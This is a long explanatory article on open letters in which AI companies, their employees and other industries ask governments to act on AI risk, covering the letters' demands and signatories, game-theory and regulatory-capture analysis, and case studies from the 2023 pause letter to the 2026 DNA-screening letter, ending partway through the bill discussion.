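# Industry open letters asking governments to act on AI risk: their demands, their signatories and the response

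## What an industry open letter is and how to judge its effect

In *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, released on 27 August 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked governments to fund cyber defense, "starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act." More than 100 other companies joined the call, including OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

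An industry open letter is a public text that several companies, or several people who work for them, sign and address to governments or to the public. It creates no legal duty for the signatories or for a government that receives it. Since 2023, AI developers, security firms, banks and AI company employees have used such letters to ask for money, laws, access to AI models, restraint in regulation, and ways to slow AI development. It is hard to establish whether any government acted because of a letter, partly because the same companies also try to influence governments in other ways.

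Lobbying is the most expensive of those routes. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), and Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). US law defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official on behalf of a client (GovInfo) and exempts material that is available to the public (U.S. Senate). Posting a letter online is therefore not a lobbying contact, but a lobbyist who raises the same letter in a senator's office makes one. By contrast, the European Union's mandatory register of lobbyists, governed by the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), covers communication campaigns and position papers, according to Wired-Gov's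 *Agreement on a Mandatory Transparency Register*.

A consultation response differs from an open letter because the government asks for it. A US agency that proposes a rule must invite comments and consider them before it finishes the rule, whereas no official has to read an open letter. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct, and no law enforces that promise. Open letters mostly ask others to act, though some come close to a promise. The August 2026 text calls on frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable general models, to provide "significant funding", but it doesn't specify an amount or a date, or name any company.

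### Who signs

When a company signs an open letter, its management takes a position on the firm's behalf. Customers, officials and journalists can later compare the firm's conduct with that position, but nobody can sue the firm for departing from it.

An executive who signs in a personal capacity commits less than a company that signs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees (Fortune, 2026). His signature did not by itself make the statement company policy. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed it separately, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces their endorsements. Still, an executive controls budgets and can fairly be asked to explain if the company acts against a statement they signed.

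Ordinary employees control no budget and cannot commit their employer to anything, but they may risk more. The Hill reported on a 2024 letter from 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns; six of them withheld their names. Anonymity is common in such letters. When more than 200 Google and OpenAI workers called for limits on military AI in February 2026, the organisers verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The *Pacing the Frontier* list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy on its first day. An anonymous signature adds to the count, but outsiders cannot check it or hold anyone to it.

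### What they ask for

The demands fall into six kinds, and one letter may contain several.

1. A warning with no demand. In 2023 AI scientists and company heads signed one sentence on the risk of human extinction from AI and asked for no particular measure. A 2025 text from the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence; more than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety described it in *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.
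2. Public money, as in the sentence about essential services above.
3. Access to models. The August 2026 signatories want governments to speed up trusted access programmes, which give vetted defenders AI models with stronger cyber abilities than the public versions.
4. Rules on others. In July 2026 Anthropic, writing alone, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarises the exchange in *Open letters about AI development*.
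5. Rules on the signatories. The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of AI development, and those tools would restrain their own employers.
6. Restraint by government. As Willison also records, 235 companies put their names to a July 2026 letter against limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

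Different demands burden different groups. Taxpayers pay for a cyber defence fund, while a crackdown on distillation burdens competitors. Signatories take on a burden only if they ask for rules on their own conduct and the government agrees.

### Why rivals sign together

The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this situation, the prisoner's dilemma. In this example with invented numbers, companies A and B can each race or be careful. Being careful means training more slowly and paying for safety work. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

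| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 8 by racing and 6 by being careful, so it races. If B races, A earns 3 by racing and 1 by being careful, so it still races. B reasons the same way, and both earn 3 when they could have earned 6. A mutual promise does not help, because each gains 2 by breaking it. A government fine of 4 for racing would reduce the payoff from racing to 4 against a careful rival and −1 against a racing one. Being careful would then pay more in both cases, so each company would earn 6 and neither would pay the fine. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect. Both companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a rule that binds them both. That reason may vanish if a third company abroad stays outside the rule and takes their customers, which is why such requests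 tend to be international.

Safety spending has the same structure, except that taxpayers can also pay. Suppose there are two companies, and each can spend 4 on protecting hospitals. Each company's spending brings both of them a benefit of 3, through fewer attacks and less public anger at AI. A company that pays alone loses 1 while its rival gains 3, so neither pays. A compulsory levy on both leaves each with a gain of 2 (two benefits of 3, less the cost of 4). If taxpayers cover the whole bill, each company gains 6. Both companies may sincerely want the hospitals protected and still prefer that taxpayers pay.

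How well the example fits depends on the payoffs. If racing against a careful rival brought only 5, each company would prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to be, and a believable promise could replace the law. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) addresses the harder case, treating AI safety as a collective action problem in which even well-meaning companies cannot adopt better practices on their own. Competition law also hinders private agreement. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, named antitrust as one of the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown.

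### When to believe a signatory

A company that wants a rule and one that only wants to look responsible can sign the same open letter. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, and a costly signal when the speaker's potential loss makes it believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that listeners discount a claim if they know the speaker has a reason to bluff, so a sincere speaker needs to do something that would cause a bluffer to lose too much. The loss may come at once, as a sunk cost, or only if the speaker backs down, which scholars call tying one's hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies both ideas to AI and counts public commitments to test models as a way of tying hands.

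By this standard, most signatures are weak evidence of sincerity. A signatory that asks for public money loses nothing even if the request succeeds. A company that asks for rules on itself risks the cost of those rules, but only to the extent that its signature makes them more likely. If a rule would cost a company 10 and signing earns it goodwill worth 1, an insincere company signs whenever its signature raises the chance of the rule by less than ten percentage points. Better evidence is money the signatory has already spent, a dated promise with a figure in it, or private lobbying for the same rule.

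Besides insincerity, the other worry is regulatory capture, in which rules or public spending come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which includes any effect of special interests on state intervention. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. This narrower definition is more useful for judging letters, since a company can ask for something that benefits everybody. It also covers more than the classic case, in which established firms back strict rules to keep newcomers out, because weak rules or no rules can be capture too.

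Bruce Yandle described the classic case in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he had expected industry to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some industry representatives feared that he would succeed. He explained this by analogy with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal drink while the bars are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for the laws, and the bootleggers provide organised backing. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the "solution" to a real public concern moves resources, including public money, to particular groups.

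The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. It argues that fears about safety provide the moral case for regulation, while established firms benefit. The analogy fits some letters well. Sophos sells security products and signed OpenAI's letter. John Peterson explained why in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, calling cyber defence a shared responsibility. Sophos can believe that and also profit from it. The theory gives readers a reason to check who gains from a law, but a firm's gain does not show that the law is bad, because the public may gain as well.

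### What researchers have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who observe AI companies' work in Washington: congressional staff, academics, and think tank and advocacy experts. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and four were with people in the EU or UK. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence, and the interviewee picked the ones they thought mattered most.

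| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding it | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers as experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The table has no row for open letters, but they plainly serve the first two channels. One interviewee called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel because governments often defer to it, and a letter signed by rival companies displays consensus. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hurt competitors, and one of those thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion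 dollars. Most did not think US policy was already captured by industry. The numbers show what a small, non-random group of experts considered important two years before the largest letters, not how often any channel changed a policy.

Two newer studies work from documents. One is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), in which Abeba Birhane, Riccardo Angius and colleagues sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The counts depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a researchers' discussion forum and 3% of the 75 from Reuters. The two annotators of each article chose identical labels for only 21 articles before settling their differences by discussion. The taxonomy is a useful list of things to look for, but Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs.

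*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Sarah Tran, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. The paper concludes that comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information, the argument in earlier scholarship that well-resourced participants gain an advantage in rulemaking through the volume of technical information they submit. It also notes that companies have great advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

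### Three tests of influence

Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. It does not prove that the group had any influence, either. Three questions help to narrow down whether it did, and an invented case shows how. In March, companies ask for a $1 billion fund to protect hospitals from cyber attack. In September, the government announces $300 million.

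One way to judge a letter's effect is to compare the government's action with the demand. Here the purpose matches, but the amount falls well short. If the government had set up a task force on AI instead, there would be little match to explain. A match is stronger evidence of influence when the request is specific, because signatories who ask for "collective action" can claim almost anything as a success.

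A letter can't be credited with action that was already under way. If a draft budget from January contained the $300 million, the letter added nothing. If the draft contained $100 million, the letter can account for at most the other $200 million. Requests for restraint are harder to judge, because a government that never meant to act will always appear to have complied. Crediting the letter in that case requires evidence of a plan that officials dropped.

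Something other than the letter may better explain a government's decision. If an attack in June had shut forty hospitals, it could have produced the money without any letter. In AI policy, the same event often prompts both the letter and the official response. Axios traces Washington's new role as gatekeeper to Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden security flaws. Private contact may also explain a decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. If an official mentions a letter when announcing a decision, the case for influence is only somewhat stronger. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references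 to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

These tests suit decisions that leave a record, such as a law, a budget line or an executive order. They work less well for agenda-setting, the channel of influence that Wei's interviewees named most often. A letter may lead officials to discuss slowing AI development instead of something else, and that change may not appear in any document.

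## 2023 to 2025: from warnings without demands to requests for and against specific laws

The first AI open letter to draw worldwide attention did not get what its signatories asked for, though it probably changed what officials talked about. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every major developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. They also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder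 Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the text did not define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify a pause.

The early signatories from industry included Musk, Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate approaches to safety. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have done the business signatories little harm. Musk stood to gain from one, because he had incorporated xAI, a future competitor of OpenAI, about two weeks before the letter's date. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the proposal a terrible idea. He said that only governments could enforce it and that a government that paused a technology it did not understand would harm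 competition.

Few of the other signatories seem to have expected a pause either. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The sample is small and limited to people willing to talk to two students, so it cannot show what share of the letter's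 31,810 signatories felt the same way. But because some people signed without supporting the request, a count of signatures overstates the support for a moratorium.

No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not attribute this to the letter, which he said lacked technical nuance. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Six months after the letter, its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he described as locked in a "race to the bottom".

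The organisers judged the letter by its effect on public debate instead. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed what had happened since: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Much of this would probably have happened anyway, because ChatGPT was already famous and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The letter did get a direct reply in April 2023, when twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act published an open letter of their own. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked for a world summit. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, complained in September that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws.

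### One sentence from the laboratory heads

In May 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word warning that calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement from the same day, noted that no Meta executives had signed.

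The pause would have stopped these companies' most valuable work, whereas the sentence did not require them to do anything. The Center for AI Safety wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. The signatories proposed no measure, so nobody can check whether a government complied. Some sceptics suspected that executives called their products dangerous to advertise how powerful the products were. That suspicion fits Altman badly, because he wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

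Politicians could also repeat the sentence without committing to any particular policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023 and proposed an international panel of experts on AI. By then the AI Act was in its final negotiations.

### The dispute over present harms

Critics objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote in response to the pause letter that the risks were concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment, and had never been about AI that was "too powerful". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, predicted that the letter would feed hype about AI and benefit the companies its signatories wanted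 to regulate. On this view, officials who spend their limited time discussing a future catastrophe with a company's executives ask fewer questions about the product it sells today.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, rejected the choice. He argued in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments and companies had to deal with misuse and misinformation and also prepare for the possibility that future AI would threaten human existence. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews partly support him, because many of the signatories they interviewed worried mainly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about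 immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public concern, whereas Narayanan worried about what companies would gain from governments.

### What governments did in 2023

The White House responded with eight voluntary commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on 21 July 2023. Among other things, the companies promised to have outside experts test new models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, develop watermarks for AI-generated content, and study risks such as bias and loss of privacy. The promises covered present harms as well as future ones. Many applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market. The signatories of the pause letter had wanted training to stop at that threshold, but the commitments let companies cross it if they tested the resulting models.

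The two open letters explain little of this. The White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on 4 May, before the extinction statement came out, and public excitement about ChatGPT is enough to explain both the meeting and the letters. Companies kept their promises unevenly. When Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public conduct in 2025, the average score was about half the available points overall and 17% on protecting model weights.

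President Joe Biden went further in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers to report very large training runs to the government. This came close to the tracking that the pause letter's signatories had requested, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm but set no binding limits.

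### European companies and the AI Act

On 30 June 2023, about two weeks after the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, more than 150 executives of European companies published an open letter titled *Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to the draft's heavy duties on foundation models (general models such as GPT-4, on which other products run), which applied regardless of how the models were used. They warned that companies would move abroad and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. The signatories wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert body that could adapt them quickly. They accepted mandatory safety testing before release and standard labels on AI-generated content.

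Most of the signatories ran companies that would buy AI, such as Siemens and Renault. Others had more at stake in the rules on foundation models, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and all three founders of Mistral AI, a French developer only a few months old. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, also signed.

Defenders of the Act thought the letter ignored the people AI could harm. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, quoted Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who called the Act's protections much needed. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, shared some of the executives' concerns but doubted they would change the law. He expected the burden to fall on startups, since large companies have "an armada of lawyers".

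Ringe was mostly right. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties, which was close to what the executives wanted. The negotiators kept binding duties in the final Act, with stricter ones for the most powerful models, but they let developers show compliance through a code of practice and exempted many open models from some of the paperwork. The letter may have contributed to those concessions, but its influence can't be separated from that of Mistral's direct lobbying.

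In September 2024 Meta coordinated a letter in which companies and researchers asked for quick and consistent decisions on the use of Europeans' data to train AI. Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024) reproduces the text. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, stressed that the signatories were not challenging the AI Act. Meta had a clear interest in the matter because in June it had paused a plan to train its models on European users' public posts after the Irish data protection authority intervened. According to OODA Loop's *Your Tech Rules Threaten to Squelch the AI Boom*, the Commission replied mildly that the next justice commissioner would be expected to make data protection law respond to both law enforcement and commercial needs.

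Meta got much of what it wanted. In a December 2024 opinion, Europe's data protection authorities accepted that a company's "legitimate interest" can sometimes justify training on personal data, and Meta began training on European posts in May 2025. But the Irish authority had asked for that opinion before the letter appeared. In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing the same principle into data protection law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, trace this proposal to the tech industry in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). They found the same request in papers from several trade associations and reported that almost every association and company had pressed for it. Because so many groups asked for the same thing, the match between the letter and the proposal is very weak evidence that the letter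 had an effect.

### Who delayed the AI Act?

By 2025 the AI Act was law, and companies asked for delays. First, dozens of startups, including Synthesia and Lovable, asked for a pause in enforcement. Days later, BeBeez reported, more than 45 business leaders published a letter known as "Stop the Clock" through the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They wanted a two-year delay to the rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the guidance and technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

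The European Commission refused almost at once. "There is no stop the clock," a spokesman told reporters at its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). But on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The change took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

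| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | With the two-year delay requested | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | August 2028 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | August 2029 | August 2028 |

The signatories got a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for those built into products, but none for general-purpose models. King & Spalding (2025), a law firm, noted that the duties for those models would begin on schedule with no grace period. Although Mistral had asked for the delay, it soon signed the voluntary code that helps developers comply. The new law also bans AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a measure the signatories had not requested.

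The outcome closely matches the half of the request about high-risk systems, but officials were discussing a delay before the letter was written. Its signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about postponement. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) referred to two meetings of EU governments in June at which a delay had come up. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said that she would decide by the end of August whether to pause if the standards were late, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. The spokesman who ruled out a pause on 4 July also mentioned a simplification package planned for later in the year. His refusal suggests that the Commission had not yet settled on a delay, so pressure after that date may have had some effect.

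The EU also faced plenty of other pressure. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE claims in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) to have led industry calls for simplifying the Act since early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that the tech industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* attributes the delay to intense business lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. There was also a practical reason for delay, since companies could not easily follow unfinished standards. The official account of the law's adoption, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the law to a request from EU leaders in October 2024 and to reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario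 Draghi, and does not mention the companies' letter.

The letter itself therefore probably had little effect. It may have helped most by showing that aircraft makers, carmakers and banks wanted a delay, not just American technology companies. The Act was reopened and delayed, although the 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories had opposed both.

### Employees against their employers

The 2024 letter from 13 current and former AI company employees, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was addressed to the companies themselves. Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the dangers they feared were still legal. They asked AI companies for four things:

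- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that allows current and former staff to discuss risks in public;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI responded that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and pointed to its anonymous hotline. After a Vox report caused an outcry in May, before the letter came out, the company had already told former staff that it would not enforce their non-disparagement agreements. None of the companies publicly accepted the letter's most demanding request, for a protected right to publish confidential information.

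On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign SB 1047, which the legislature had passed in August. They argued that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe dangers. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

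Their employers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic had asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill. Signing therefore meant more for employees of OpenAI, Google or Meta, who were publicly contradicting management, than for those at Anthropic or xAI.

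Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He then asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, audits and special liability.

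SB 53 also adopted part of what *A Right to Warn* had asked for. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, and they may not punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers. This protection does not cover employees who go to the press. Drafts of SB 1047 contained whistleblower rules before the letter appeared, so the letter is more likely to have strengthened an existing idea than to have put it on the agenda.

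### Who was signing by 2025

The largest letter of 2025, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The institute now lists 134,015 signatures, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the laboratory heads who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign. The ban would go much further than the six-month pause requested in 2023, though the letter does not name a law or a body that would enforce it.

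Companies' requests became more concrete, and many came from businesses that use AI. In March 2025 more than 90 European companies, including Airbus, urged the EU to take "radical action" to reduce its reliance on foreign technology, as Nover reported in *Europe’s biggest companies want to “Buy European”*. Four months later Airbus's chief executive asked for a two-year delay to specific duties in one law. Requests from AI company employees had also become more specific within a single summer, moving from four general principles to one bill.

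## June 2026: two letters that each asked for one thing

In June 2026, AI executives, biologists and DNA manufacturers published an open letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. About ten days later, cybersecurity leaders asked the Commerce Department in another open letter to lift export controls on two Anthropic models. The department lifted the controls within sixteen days, but Congress had not passed a DNA screening law by mid-November.

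### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online from companies that build the requested sequence and ship it. Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. Both speed up work on vaccines and basic biology, but a malicious buyer could use either to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. Private companies began working on safeguards after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop voluntary screening.

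Before shipping an order, a seller that screens compares the requested sequence with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and verifies that the customer is legitimate. The June signatories also wanted sellers to keep records of every order, so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed both checks. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter (Quartz, 2026), and the foundation published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

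Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The letter had 69 signatories at first, and nearly 60 more people signed later. The signatories included two winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Hassabis was one), former national security officials, and executives of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM.

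Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed. A sceptic could sign because the signatories called the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed" and argued that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. Unlike the laboratory heads in 2023, who agreed on a danger but proposed no measure, they supported a specific measure despite disagreeing about the danger.

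### Who would bear the duty

The law that the AI executives wanted would put no duty on AI companies, so they gave up almost nothing by signing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in Fortune that they were asking for safeguards against a threat their own technology had helped create. Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk* (2026) raised the possibility that AI giants were grabbing power to crush competition. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not compete with DNA sellers and the law would not burden a new AI company. A better complaint is that the executives backed a rule that would burden other people, and that it might ease the pressure for duties on their own models.

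It still makes sense to put this duty on DNA sellers, because their checks can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer had help from Claude, an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, or a textbook. A safeguard inside one AI model affects only the people who use that model. Wormuth, a former US Army secretary who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, said she signed because screening was a practical way to reduce a growing risk. This does not rule out duties for AI companies, and the signatories did not claim that it did.

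Many DNA sellers also wanted the law. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, describes tests in which several US companies were willing to ship fragments of tightly controlled viruses to home addresses without asking questions. It adds that leading companies and the consortium had long wanted rules that would let companies compete on equal terms. Gammack, Ansa's chief executive, wrote in The Scientist that it was not safe to leave biosecurity to the honour system.

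Their support also fits Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists. Companies that already screen would face few new costs, while competitors that don't would face many. One signatory, Kevin Flyangolts, runs Aclid, which sells screening software and would probably gain customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the problems US policymakers need to manage.

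In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) reply that uniform standards would prevent capture and that mandatory screening would cost little. They cite a British analysis that estimated £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would stop one, and nobody can measure either well. Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for the law. The paper's claim of low costs is more convincing for checking sequences, where free software exists, than for investigating customers, which takes staff time. Even so, a rule that raises some competitors' costs is capture in Wei's sense only if it also harms the public, and the critics have not shown that this one would.

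### Three bills and a White House policy

The signatories praised "the legislative efforts currently underway" and wanted Congress to act "this session", but they named no bill. They also suggested that states consider requirements modelled on existing federal and industry guidelines.

The main bill before Congress was S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced on 29 January (U.S. Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). It would direct the commerce secretary to make DNA sellers screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Sellers would also undergo audits and help detect customers who split an order between companies. Fines could reach $750,000 for a company and $500,000 for an individual (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization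 and Innovation Act of 2026*). OpenAI went further than the letter by endorsing this bill by name.

A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). A narrower bill from April 2025, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), concerns technical standards for screening. House leaders put it on the floor schedule for the week of 20 July.

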